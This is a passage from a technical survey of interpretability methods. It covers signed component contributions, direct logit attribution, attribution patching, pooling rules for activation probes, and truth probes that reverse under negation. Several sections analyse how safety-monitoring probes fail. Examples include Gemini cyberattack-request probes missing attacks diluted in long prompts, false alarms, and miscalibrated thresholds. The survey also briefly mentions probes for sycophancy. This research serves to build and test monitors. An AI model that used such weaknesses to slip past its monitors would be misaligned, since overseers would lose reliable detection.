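| **Sum of absolute values** | 0.4 | 12 | 8 | 2 |

The net sum, which is the ordinary probe score, can't distinguish Text 1, where almost nothing happens, from Text 2, where Head C cancels most of what the others wrote. It also can't distinguish Text 3, where one head outweighs another, from Text 4, where every component makes a small negative contribution. The separate totals distinguish all four texts.

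The sum of absolute values measures how much the components wrote in total, but not in which direction. Text 3 would still get 8 if Head A had written +5 and Head C −3, although the score would then be +2. Reporting both the net sum s and the absolute sum A lets readers recover the positive total, (A + s)/2, and the negative total, (s − A)/2.

A weakness of the separate totals is that, unlike the net sum, they depend on what counts as one component. If Heads A and C are in the same attention layer and the researcher reports by layer, their contributions to Text 3 merge into a single −2. The positive total then falls to 0, and Text 3 looks just like Text 4. Splitting components further can raise the absolute sum but never lower it. For example, an MLP layer that contributes −0.3 could easily contain neurons contributing +10 and −10.3.

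Chance would also produce large opposing totals. If 1,024 heads each contribute 0.1 with a random sign, their absolute values sum to about 102, while the net sum is typically about 3 in either direction. So a large total of negative contributions is, alone, weak evidence that anything is suppressing the feature.

Each contribution also needs to be compared with the component's average contribution. Head C contributed −5 to Texts 2 and 3, but if it contributes −5 to nearly every text, it acts as a constant offset. The contribution relative to the average is w·(o − ō), where ō is the component's average output. These centred contributions add up to the score minus the average score.

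### Direct logit attribution

Researchers most often split up a score in this way when they study a model's predictions. A language model computes a number called a logit for every possible next token, and a higher logit means a higher probability. Each token has an output vector u, and its logit is the dot product of u with the final residual stream. The lead of "Mary" over "John" is therefore a score along the direction u_Mary − u_John, and every component's contribution to that lead is

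(u_Mary − u_John)·o

Direct logit attribution splits a logit into contributions from each component. Layer normalisation rescales the final residual stream before the logits are computed, so the split is exact only if we treat that rescaling as fixed.

A component can contribute positively to a logit difference just by lowering the logit that is subtracted. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe a component that subtracts 1 from the logit of any name that has already appeared twice. After "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", it lowers the "John" logit by 1, which raises the difference between "Mary" and "John" by 1 without writing anything about Mary. They recommend checking the two logits separately.

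Direct logit attribution also assumes that whatever a component writes stays in the stream until the end. In 2023, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a head for which this is false. They studied GELU-4L, a small language model with four layers and 512 entries in its residual stream. To track how much of a component's output b remains in a later vector a, they used the projection ratio

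PR(a, b) = a·b / ‖b‖²

A ratio of 1 means that a extends as far along b as b itself does, 0 means that a has no extent along b, and a negative ratio means that a extends in the opposite direction along b.

On 300 samples of training text, the ratio for the output of L0H2, a head in the first layer, stayed at about 1 through the first two layers and fell close to 0 after the third layer's attention heads. Six of those eight heads had consistently negative ratios, and together they typically removed about 91 percent of what L0H2 had written.

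To test whether the six heads wrote in the opposite direction to L0H2 only by coincidence, Janiak and colleagues subtracted L0H2's output from the input that determines what the six heads copy, and changed nothing else. The six heads' negative ratios went to about zero, and the ratio in the stream after that layer was 0.91 instead of 0.12. The heads were therefore reading L0H2's output and writing back its negative.

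This erasure makes direct logit attribution misleading for both L0H2 and the later heads. The method assigns L0H2 positive contributions to certain tokens, although later heads remove most of its output before the final layer. It assigns the later heads negative contributions, which wrongly suggests that they suppress those tokens independently of L0H2. Across 30 samples, L0H2's contributions and those of the erasing heads had a correlation of −0.70, and the erasing heads cancelled about 61 percent of L0H2's apparent effect on average.

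One of the paper's prompts was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the". The model correctly ranks "bottom" above "top", and direct logit attribution assigns a substantial share of this result to L0H2. Janiak and colleagues then fed L0H2 unrelated text 300 times. Its apparent push towards "bottom" hardly changed, so it can't have come from the content of the prompt. Other heads with large contributions lost much of their apparent effect in the same test.

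An activation probe's result therefore depends on the layer it reads. A probe aligned with L0H2's output would get a large contribution from that head in the second layer and a much smaller net contribution in the third. The third layer's heads would have lowered the score, but L0H2 wrote much the same thing whatever the text was, so saying that they suppressed a concept would be an overstatement.

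Janiak and colleagues examined one small model and focused on one head. Gerstner and Schütze later found that depletion neurons predominate in the last layers of larger models, as one would expect if erasure were common. But we can't tell from a neuron's weights which component's output it removes on a given text.

### Negative components and complete-looking circuits

Some heads consistently push against the answer the model gives. If a researcher replaces the output of such a head with its output on an unrelated prompt, the model does better at the task. These negative components make it harder to find a circuit, a set of components responsible for some behaviour. The usual test of a proposed circuit is to disable everything outside it and measure how much of the behaviour remains.

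Suppose a model's lead for the right answer is 3, made up of +8 from positive components and −5 from negative ones. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that disabling one component doesn't affect the others.

| Circuit includes | Lead | Share of the full model |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 3 | 100% |
| Half the positive total, none of the negative | 4 | 133% |
| Three eighths of the positive total, none of the negative | 3 | 100% |
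| Half of each | 1.5 | 50% |
| Half the positive total, all of the negative | −1 | −33% |

The third circuit looks perfect even though it lacks most of the positive components and every negative one. The fourth represents the model's internal balance better but appears half finished. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an unsolved problem. One proposal is to compare the model's entire output distribution with the circuit's using KL divergence, which penalises deviations in either direction but also picks up changes unrelated to the task. Reporting how much of the positive and negative totals each circuit includes would at least show that the third has 37.5 percent of the positive total and 0 percent of the negative total.

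In real models the components do affect each other. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which have little effect until a researcher disables another head, and then replace part of its contribution. In one earlier study, they replaced about 70 percent of the lost contribution. If a head contributes +4 and its backups replace 70 percent of that, disabling it lowers the lead by only 1.2.

A negative component may also be calibrating another one. Suppose head A writes +4, and head B reads A's output and writes −2 in response. Direct logit attribution assigns +4 to A and −2 to B. If we disable A, the lead falls by only 2, because B no longer has anything to cancel. A's direct effect is 4, its indirect effect through B is −2, and its total effect is 2. Path patching can measure the direct and indirect effects separately by changing A's output only as one chosen later component receives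 it.

### Attribution patching

Activation patching measures the total effect, but it needs a separate run of the model for each component, which quickly becomes impractical for individual neurons. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and token for a single 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B.

Attribution patching is a fast approximation. If a is a component's activation on the original prompt, a′ its activation on the other prompt and M the measure of the model's output, the estimated effect of swapping a for a′ is

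(a′ − a)·∇M

where ∇M is the gradient, which gives how fast M changes as each entry of a changes. Two forward runs and one backward run give the estimate for every component at once. Unlike direct logit attribution, this method includes a component's effects through later components, since the gradient passes through them. But it treats the rest of the network as a straight line.

Kramár and colleagues identify two ways the estimate can miss an important component. The first occurs when a head already puts nearly all of its attention on one token. A small change in the head's inputs then has almost no effect, so the gradient is close to zero, even though swapping in the other prompt's activation could move the attention elsewhere. Their improved method, AtP*, recomputes the attention directly and uses the gradient only for what comes after.

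The second problem is cancellation between direct and indirect effects. To diagnose it, researchers divided the size of each component's direct effect by the size of its total effect. Among neurons that had a direct effect, the median ratio was 0.77. The worst misses that they corrected had ratios of 5.35, 12.2 and 0.

With a ratio of 5.35, a total effect of +1 would consist of a direct effect of +5.35 and an indirect effect of −4.35. If the straight-line approximation overstates the indirect effect by 20 percent, it gives −5.22, and the estimated total falls from 1 to 0.13. With a ratio of 12.2, overstating the indirect effect by 9 percent would be enough to reduce the estimated total to about zero. The neuron with a ratio of 0 had no direct effect, so any cancellation there must have been between different indirect routes.

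AtP* reduces this problem by computing the estimate once for each layer, with the gradient through that layer blocked, and averaging the absolute values. Suppose the model has ten layers and the whole indirect effect in the example runs through one later layer. Blocking that layer gives 5.35, blocking the neuron's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other eight leaves the estimate at 0.13. The formula divides the sum by nine rather than ten, which gives 0.71, much closer to the true value of 1.

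The absolute values prevent cancellation but discard the sign, so AtP* can identify which components matter but not whether they raise or lower the metric. Kramár and colleagues were interested only in magnitude and intended researchers to check the top candidates with real patching. They also found that the cancellation tends to be specific to a particular pair of prompts, so the extra step helps less when averaging over many pairs.

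### The second-order correction

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, give a more general account of the error. With δ = a′ − a, the true effect of the swap is

∇M·δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

where H, the Hessian, describes how the gradient itself changes as the activation changes. Attribution patching keeps only the first term. Zhang and Wang found that the second term comes mostly from how the rest of the network responds to the swap, and hardly at all from the curvature of the patched neuron's own activation function. The network's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as the neuron's, with almost no correlation between the two. Using the neuron's curvature to correct the estimate gave errors above 750 percent, worse than no correction.

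They therefore compute the second term for the whole network, which takes one extra backward run. They also define a reliability score, the size of the second term divided by the size of the first. Adding the second term can reverse the sign of an estimate only if this score is above 1. For instance, an estimate of +0.5 with a second term of −0.8 has a score of 1.6 and a corrected value of −0.3.

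The score should also detect the cancellations that Kramár and colleagues described, because these make the first term small. In the example with a true effect of 1 and an estimate of 0.13, the score would be about 6.7 if all of the missing 0.87 came from the second term.

When the swap is large, one correction may overshoot, so Zhang and Wang also split the swap into several smaller steps and correct each one. They measured the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. These are three of their fourteen combinations of model and task.

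| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, choosing the right name | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, recalling facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Pythia-410M, choosing the right name | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

The correction was very effective in the first case and barely helped in the second. In the third, the one-step version more than doubled the error. At a threshold of 0.3, the reliability score flagged 89 percent of the badly wrong estimates in Pythia-410M, but only 36 percent of the components it flagged had badly wrong estimates. The score is better suited to choosing which estimates to recheck than which to discard.

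An uncorrected error can make a component look less important than it is. Activation patching ranked one GPT-2 head, known to detect repeated tokens, 7th in importance on the name task. Attribution patching underestimated the head's effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th. The reliability score flagged the head at 1.32, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

Zhang and Wang describe AtP* as a fix that uses only local curvature. This is fair for its attention step, but AtP* also blocks gradients through whole layers, which addresses downstream effects. Zhang and Wang left AtP* out of their main comparison because it works on components of a different size, so their results don't show which method handles cancellation better.

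Even a perfect estimate of total effect can be zero for a component that writes a great deal. If a component's direct effect is +5 and its indirect effect is −5, its total effect is zero, and activation patching will correctly return zero.

### A comparison in reward models

Reward models, which score a chatbot's responses during training, have a built-in linear probe that reads the final activation. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) used two such models to test whether the components with the largest direct contributions also matter most when patched. These direct contributions are the terms of a plain sum over components and don't use the gradients of attribution patching.

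Each model has 64 components, an attention block and an MLP in each of 32 layers. For one pair of better and worse responses in each of three categories, Nadaf ranked the components twice, by the size of their contribution and by the size of the change when their output was replaced with their output on the worse response. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings are identical.

| Category | Skywork | ArmoRM |
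|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.45 | −0.28 |
| Correctness | −0.26 | +0.13 |
| Safety | −0.07 | +0.08 |

In the Skywork model's helpfulness pair, the last three MLPs had the largest contributions, led by the final one with 5.6. Under patching, components in the first two layers had the largest effects, led by the first MLP with 30.3, while the late MLPs had almost no effect.

The early layers' effects are easy to explain, since everything after them uses their output. Nadaf attributes the late layers' small effects to redundancy, with other components making up for the loss, but no component comes after the final MLP to do this. Ignoring the final normalisation, swapping that MLP's output must change the score by exactly the difference between its contributions to the two responses. It may have contributed nearly the same amount to both, or the normalisation or the responses' different lengths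 may have interfered.

The comparison covers only six pairs of responses across the two models. It also uses absolute values, so it doesn't show how often patching a component with a negative contribution raises the score. It is still good evidence that a list of contributions can't replace an intervention.

### Negative signals in brain imaging

Functional MRI pools activity in a similar way. The scanner divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, often about 3 mm across, and returns one signal for the huge number of cells in each. A negative signal may come from a high baseline, as in Marquardt and colleagues' experiment with the grey disk. Even if the baseline is sound and the signal does drop during a task, we still have to ask whether the cells are less active.

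The signal is hard to interpret because it depends on blood oxygen, which reflects both supply and consumption. Active tissue uses more oxygen, but the percentage rise in blood flow is normally two to four times as large, so the blood contains less oxygen-depleted haemoglobin and the signal rises. If flow rises too little, the signal can fall even though the tissue is using more oxygen. In one standard model, a 23 percent rise in oxygen use with only a 5 percent rise in flow lowers the signal by 1.3 percent.

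Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025), in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, tested how often this happens by estimating blood flow and oxygen use alongside the ordinary signal in 40 people. In about 40 percent of the voxels with a significant signal change, oxygen use changed in the opposite direction. In some voxels, the signal rose when people recalled events from their own lives and fell when they did mental arithmetic, both relative to a simple control task.

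| Task | Signal | Blood flow | Oxygen use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling events | +0.32% | +5.94% | +3.54% |
| Mental arithmetic | −0.29% | −0.47% | +1.68% |

Oxygen use rose in both tasks. Because these are the same voxels, a permanent quirk of their blood vessels can't explain the difference.

Some of the 40 percent could be noise, since noise can easily give the wrong sign for a voxel whose oxygen use barely changes. This is less of a problem for the regional results. Of nine regions with a negative signal during arithmetic, none had a significant fall in oxygen use and two had a significant rise, though without a correction for testing several regions. Small decreases may also have been missed.

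Glucose measurements support the same conclusion. *Task-evoked deactivations* (2026) found that glucose use rose during a task in parts of the prefrontal and posterior cingulate cortex where the MRI signal stayed level or fell.

There is also good evidence on the other side. In *Characterising the Diffusion Functional Signature of Negative BOLD With Interleaved TMS‐fMRI*, de Riedmatten, Spencer and colleagues (2026) review studies that recorded electrical activity directly and found that negative signals accompanied inhibition and, in some cases, reduced firing. Other studies they cite link negative signals to large increases in activity, as in seizures, when oxygen use exceeds supply. In their experiment, magnetic pulses over the right motor cortex produced a negative signal in the left motor cortex. A second type of scan, sensitive to the slight swelling of active cells and less dependent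 on blood, detected no change there. They take this to mean that the cells' structure hardly changed, which does not establish how much inhibition occurred.

A negative signal may reflect less local activity, but it doesn't prove it. Local activity is also a total, so it can hide opposing changes. Technology Networks' *Two Neuron Types Could Explain Brain Imaging Signals* reports on a mouse study led by Agnès Landemard of University College London, which recorded thousands of neurons together with blood flow. When a mouse became aroused, some neurons fired more and others fired less. The two groups partly cancelled, so the average firing rate predicted blood flow poorly. A model with a separate term for each group did much better, and it worked across brain regions and states of arousal. The researchers suggest that regions had seemed to follow different rules because they contain the two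 groups in different proportions.

Researchers often also average over all the voxels in a region, and they must then choose what to report, as they do with a probe. *Imaging the neural circuitry and chemical control of aggressive motivation* (2008) plotted the average of only the positive voxels in each region, on the grounds that the negative ones reflected a different process. If 60 voxels are at +1 percent and 40 are at −1 percent, this method gives +1 percent, while the ordinary average is +0.2 percent. Averaging only the positive voxels can never give a negative result, and it would give a positive one even in a region that contained only noise.

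## Pooling scores over tokens

Researchers use a pooling rule to combine a probe's token scores into one score for a whole prompt or reply, and the choice of rule can determine the score's sign. For example, the same text can score −0.275 under one rule and +4 under another.

### Six pooling rules

Let sₜ = w·hₜ + b be the score of token t in a text of T tokens. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar et al., 2025) compared six ways of combining these scores.

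| Rule | Pooled score | What a negative result means |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | s_T | The last token scores below zero |
| Mean | (s₁ + … + s_T)/T | The negative scores outweigh the positive ones |
| Maximum | max(s₁, …, s_T) | Every token scores below zero |
| Maximum of rolling means | The highest average over any k consecutive tokens | Every run of k tokens averages below zero |
| Softmax-weighted | Σₜ aₜsₜ, with aₜ proportional to exp(sₜ/φ) | The average is below zero even though high scores count for more |
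| Attention | Σₜ aₜ(v·hₜ) + b, with aₜ proportional to exp(q·hₜ) | The tokens that get the most weight average below zero |

In the last two rows, the weights aₜ add up to 1. The temperature φ controls how much more weight the softmax rule gives to high scores. The rule approaches the maximum as φ approaches zero, and the mean as φ becomes very large. The attention rule uses two learned directions, q to compute a token's weight and v to compute its score.

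If the maximum score is negative, every token's score is negative. The mean can be negative even when some tokens score above zero, because many slightly negative scores can outweigh a few strongly positive ones. If the softmax-weighted score is negative, the plain mean must also be negative, since giving more weight to high scores can't lower the average. This doesn't hold for attention, because q may give more weight to low-scoring tokens.

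The last-token score directly measures only one activation, but that activation is the only one that can reflect the whole text, because information in most language models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones.

For some pooling rules, the sign has no such interpretation. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, trained probes to estimate whether a model's forecasts were correct. One of their rules, covariance pooling, computes

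(1/T)(XL)ᵀ(XR)

where X has one row per token and L and R are learned matrices. A linear readout then turns the result into a score. Multiplying every activation by −1 leaves this expression unchanged, so a negative score can't mean that the tokens lie on the negative side of some direction.

### One text under six rules

Suppose we run an anger probe on a polite letter of 100 tokens that contains one insult. Five tokens score +4 and the other 95 score −0.5. The scores add up to 20 − 47.5 = −27.5, so the mean is −0.275.

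| Rule | Pooled score |
|---|---|
| Last token | −0.5, or +4 if the letter ends on one of the five tokens |
| Mean | −0.275 |
| Maximum | +4 |
| Maximum of rolling means, k = 10 | +1.75 if the five tokens are adjacent, −0.05 if they are 20 tokens apart |
| Softmax-weighted, φ = 5 | +0.02 |
| Attention | +1.05 if each of the five tokens gets ten times the weight of any other, −0.48 if it gets a tenth |

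These numbers are all correct, but they measure different things. The maximum is positive because some of the letter is angry, and the mean is negative because most of it is calm. Someone who saw only the −0.275 might conclude that the model was suppressing anger, even though the probe clearly detected the insult.

A rule's settings can matter as much as the rule itself. McKenzie and colleagues used φ = 5, which gives this letter a score of almost exactly zero. The letter would score −0.16 with φ = 10 and +3.22 with φ = 1. They also used 40-token windows for the rolling means. If the other 39 tokens in a window each score −0.5, a single token would have to score above 19.5 to make the window's mean positive.

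### Text length

If the insult stays the same and the polite part gets longer, the mean changes sign.

| Tokens in the letter | Mean | Softmax-weighted, φ = 5 | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | +0.63 | +1.53 | +4 |
| 45 | 0 | +0.56 | +4 |
| 100 | −0.28 | +0.02 | +4 |
| 1,000 | −0.48 | −0.45 | +4 |

The formatting tokens that mark where each turn in a chat begins and ends can also have this effect. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, found that these tokens made up 53 percent of their training examples for one behaviour, and excluded them because they were identical in both classes. With that share, if the formatting tokens score −1 and the other tokens average +0.8, the mean over all tokens is about −0.15.

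The maximum has the opposite problem, because a longer text has more chances to contain a high score by accident. Suppose the tokens of harmless texts have independent, normally distributed scores with a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1. About 2.3 percent of tokens will score above zero, and the maximum will be positive for 21 percent of texts with 10 tokens, 90 percent of texts with 100 tokens, and practically all texts with 1,000. Scores of neighbouring tokens are usually correlated, which makes this increase slower but doesn't prevent it. A positive maximum in a long text is therefore fairly weak evidence of presence, though a negative maximum is stronger evidence of absence in a long text than in a short one.

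### Averaging probabilities

Researchers can also convert each token's score to a probability σ(sₜ) before averaging. Since σ(0) = 0.5, an average below 0.5 can be read as negative and one above 0.5 as positive. This sign can differ from the sign of the average score.

Suppose the letter with the insult had 40 tokens instead, with a probability of 0.98 for each of the five angry tokens and 0.38 for each of the others. The average score would be +0.06, but the average probability would be 0.45. The two averages give opposite classifications at every length from 25 to 44 tokens.

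They can also disagree in the other direction. If four tokens score +1 and one scores −10, the average score is −1.2 but the average probability is 0.58, because σ limits how much one token can contribute. A score of +10 counts hardly more than +4, so averaging probabilities is closer to taking a vote among the tokens.

The order of the two texts also changes, because the letter has the higher average score but the five-token text has the higher average probability.

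### Fitting on one kind of activation and reading another

For a linear probe, the average of the token scores equals the score of the average activation. A researcher who computes w and b from averaged activations can therefore score a new text consistently by averaging its token scores. This consistency is not guaranteed if she fits the probe at the last token and reads it at every token, or fits it on averages and reads it at single tokens.

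Suppose true answers average +2 along w at the last token and false ones average −2. Earlier tokens might average +3 whether the answer is true or false, because they are different words in different positions. The last-token score would separate the two classes well, but the maximum score over all tokens would be positive for nearly every answer.

In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested this kind of mismatch on three language models and two concepts, the truth of an answer and the sentiment of a restaurant or shop review. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. For maximum pooling, they applied the direction fitted at the last token to every token of the answer or review. For mean pooling, they recomputed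 the direction from averaged activations.

| Concept | Model | AUROC of last token | Change with maximum | Change with mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | Llama | 0.957 | −0.051 | −0.016 |
| Truth | Qwen | 0.957 | −0.092 | −0.007 |
| Truth | Gemma | 0.969 | −0.101 | −0.013 |
| Sentiment | Llama | 0.983 | −0.043 | +0.006 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.968 | −0.078 | +0.015 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 0.982 | −0.054 | +0.009 |

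The maximum was significantly worse than the last token in all six cases. The mean differed from the last token much less, and none of its gains on sentiment was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Sadeghi and Becker never fitted a direction on all token positions, and they say the result shows only that a last-token direction transfers badly to other tokens. The maximum might do better with a direction fitted for that purpose.

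They also tried the reverse mismatch, taking directions from averaged activations and scoring new texts by their highest-scoring token. This never beat last-token reading, probably because single tokens are much noisier than averages. Suppose texts with a concept average +0.5, texts without it average −0.5, and the independent noise in each token has a standard deviation of 3. Averaging over 100 tokens reduces the noise to 0.3, so the sign of the average is right for about 95 percent of texts, compared with 57 percent for the sign of a single token's score. Researchers who track a concept token by token, as Sofroniew and colleagues do with emotions, can't assume that a direction will be as accurate on single tokens as it is on whole passages.

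### Short training texts and very long prompts

Google DeepMind ran into both problems, length and mismatch, when it built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained most of their probes on short prompts, because training on long ones was expensive, and then tested the probes on requests combined with whole code repositories. The harmless prompts in this test averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

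Some of their probes used a different rule for reading than for training. In one, they trained a mean probe and then took the maximum of an exponential moving average, which updates at each token as

mₜ = 0.5sₜ + 0.5mₜ₋₁

In another, they trained an attention probe with several heads, each with its own q and v. They replaced each head's weighted average with its maximum and added up the maxima, a rule they call MultiMax.

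| Training rule | Reading rule | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Mean | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Mean | Maximum of moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention | Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention | MultiMax | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Rolling attention | Rolling attention | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The mean probe missed nearly every attack, as expected from the arithmetic. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, 100 tokens that score +10 raise the mean by only about 0.001. Weighting tokens by attention gives limited help, because even if each of those 100 tokens gets 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary token, together they get only about 10 percent of the total weight.

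Reading the same kinds of probe with a maximum nearly eliminated the misses but caused many false alarms. On shorter, harmless conversations about computer security, the switch raised the mean-trained probe's false alarm rate from 8 to 75 percent. Training with the same maximum rule used for reading didn't always prevent false alarms. A MultiMax probe with 20 heads raised them on 82 percent of the long harmless prompts, though another MultiMax probe did so on only 8 percent. With MultiMax, a negative score no longer rules out positive tokens, because one head's maximum can be positive while the others' are negative enough to outweigh it.

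The last row of the table shows the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments. It computes attention-weighted averages within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest one. This way, the rest of the prompt can't dilute an attack, and a single odd token usually can't trigger the probe. An ordinary attention probe did about as well when trained on long prompts (1.3 percent of attacks missed, 1.2 percent false alarms), but at 22 times the training cost. So the attention rule can handle long text, but it didn't learn to from short examples.

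### Why studies disagree about the best rule

Most of the disagreement seems to come from differences in where the evidence lies in the text. McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes on one layer of Llama-3.3-70B, using short synthetic texts in which either a lot or very little was at stake, and tested the probes on six other datasets, including medical notes and chatbot conversations. Attention, softmax-weighted and mean pooling did best and differed little, while last-token reading did consistently poorly. The two maximum rules came close to the best ones only on a dataset of medical dialogues. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that a conversation's stakes usually depend on its whole context, but that in the medical dialogues a few specific words may be enough.

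Bajwa and Poesio found the same pattern for high-stakes conversations in a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, and the opposite pattern for sycophancy. Their sycophantic examples were replies that agreed with a user's false claim. The best probes of each kind had the following AUROCs on data from outside the training distribution.

| Behaviour | Best probe | AUROC | Weakest rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes | Logistic regression, mean | 0.774 | Last token |
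| Sycophancy | Difference of means, last token | 0.879 | Mean |

The sycophantic and honest replies followed a template and usually differed only in the final word, such as the name of a country. Averaging over the template weakened the signal. The last token worked well because it came right after the word that differed. Attention pooling also did well because it could learn which tokens to weight, and in one example it put 38 percent of its weight on the answer. Bajwa and Poesio caution that these probes may partly detect that a reply echoes the user, which also happens in honest agreement.

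On the high-stakes conversations, attention pooling had an AUROC of 0.755, slightly below the 0.774 for mean pooling. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) reports a larger loss. Its probes predicted whether a safety classifier would label a model's reply unsafe. To let a probe trained on one model work on another, Bakker and Louizos replaced each activation with its angular distances from a fixed set of 600 reference activations. Attention pooling was consistently worse than the mean on both datasets. Giving more weight to unsafe replies, the rarer class, narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The remaining gap was largest for long replies on one dataset and for medium-length replies on the other.

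Attention performed about as well as the mean when Bakker and Louizos used ordinary activations instead of the distances, so they don't blame the attention rule in general. They leave the cause open but mention the amount of data as a possibility. They had only 600 training prompts per dataset, and an attention probe has to learn which tokens to weight as well as how to score them. McKenzie and colleagues' results support this explanation, because their mean probe was the strongest with small training datasets and attention caught up only with more data.

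These studies therefore don't contradict each other as much as their rankings suggest. McKenzie and colleagues trained each probe under the rule they tested it with, while Sadeghi and Becker used a last-token direction when they took the maximum. The Gemini probes were tested on prompts far longer than those they were trained on. For a new concept, it's probably more useful to ask whether the evidence lies in one word or throughout the text, and how long the texts will be, than to look for a rule that is best in general.

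### Good ranking with a misplaced zero

Most of these comparisons use AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a probe gives two high-stakes texts −1 and −2, and two low-stakes texts −5 and −6. Its AUROC is a perfect 1, but all four scores are negative, so someone going by the sign would label every text low-stakes. Sarfati and colleagues point out that AUROC stays the same under any rescaling that preserves the order, so a probe can rank well and still be badly calibrated. This applies to rescaling the pooled score, but rescaling the token scores before pooling can change the order of the texts, as averaging probabilities did.

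The high-stakes probes are a real example. The best one had an average AUROC of 0.916 on the six test sets, but McKenzie and colleagues found that the probabilities were usually too low, so a text with a score slightly below zero may have been more likely than not to be high-stakes. A good AUROC also doesn't guarantee good results at a strict threshold. With the false-alarm rate limited to 1 percent, the best probe detected 43 percent of the high-stakes texts.

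McKenzie and colleagues worked around the misplaced zero when they combined the probe with a language model that needs more compute. They wanted to send the model the texts with the least certain probe classifications, and chose those with scores closest to the median rather than to a probability of 0.5. This made sense for their test sets, in which exactly half the texts were high-stakes. If only 1 percent were high-stakes, the median would lie well inside the low-stakes group.

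Bajwa and Poesio chose AUROC partly because thresholds aren't comparable across their probes, or between the training distribution and new data. Kramár and colleagues needed a threshold, so they chose one for each probe on separate validation data, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The resulting threshold is a reference point that reflects how they weighted the two kinds of error.

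## When context reverses what a direction means

A probe's scores can change sign with the context even after a researcher has fixed its orientation, reference point and pooling rule. For example, a probe that gives true sentences positive scores may give them negative scores when they contain "not" or follow a long conversation about whether the model is conscious. Most work on these reversals concerns truth probes, whose labels are fairly easy to check.

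### Two directions for truth

Early truth probes worked well on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" but often failed on sentences like "The city of Paris is not in France". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the failure with a model that has two truth directions. They approximate the activation at the end of a statement as

h ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

where μ is the average activation for the statement's topic. The truth label τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and the polarity p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general direction t_G points from false to true in both kinds of statement. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones.

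Suppose a probe w has w·t_G = 0.3 and w·t_P = 0.7. Its scores relative to μ are as follows.

| Statement | τ | p | From t_G | From t_P | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | +0.3 | +0.7 | +1.0 |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | +1 | −0.3 | −0.7 | −1.0 |
| Paris is not in Japan | +1 | −1 | +0.3 | −0.7 | −0.4 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | −0.3 | +0.7 | +0.4 |

This probe separates true from false affirmative statements perfectly, but it ranks every false negated statement above every true one. For "Paris is not in Japan", t_G contributes +0.3, the same as for "Paris is in France". The −0.4 could still mislead a researcher into concluding that the model takes "Paris is not in Japan" to be false, or that something is suppressing its truth.

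The product τ·p is +1 whenever the statement would be true with any "not" removed. So one can think of t_P as tracking whether the statement pairs a city with its own country, such as Paris with France, and t_G as tracking whether the whole statement is true.

Bürger and colleagues estimated both directions by least squares at layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B, using statements on topics such as the locations of cities and the symbols of chemical elements. They then tested the directions on held-out topics. The AUROC of t_G was close to 1 for both affirmative and negated statements. The AUROC of t_P was close to 1 for affirmative statements but close to 0 for negated ones, which means that t_P almost always scored false negated statements above true ones.

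The formula also shows when an ordinary probe will reverse. If half of the affirmative training statements are true, their difference of means is 2(t_G + t_P). A negated statement lies at τ(t_G − t_P) from its topic mean, so it scores

2(t_G + t_P)·τ(t_G − t_P) = 2τ(‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²)

The probe therefore reverses on negated statements if t_P is longer than t_G. If the training set has equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, t_P cancels from the difference of means, leaving only 2t_G.

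*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) reports a reversal in a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. A direction fitted on affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on other affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones. The truth directions for affirmative and negated statements had a cosine similarity of −0.415. If these two directions were equally long, t_P would be about 1.6 times as long as t_G, and a difference-of-means direction would reverse on negated statements whenever affirmative ones made up more than about 71 percent of its training set.

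Vicidomini also looked for the main direction of difference between true and false sentences in a mixture of affirmative and negated pairs, without using the polarity labels. This direction nearly coincided with t_P (cosine 0.959) and had little overlap with t_G (0.157). Neither orientation of such an axis would be right for both affirmative and negated sentences, even if truth labels were used to choose one.

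### Early and middle layers

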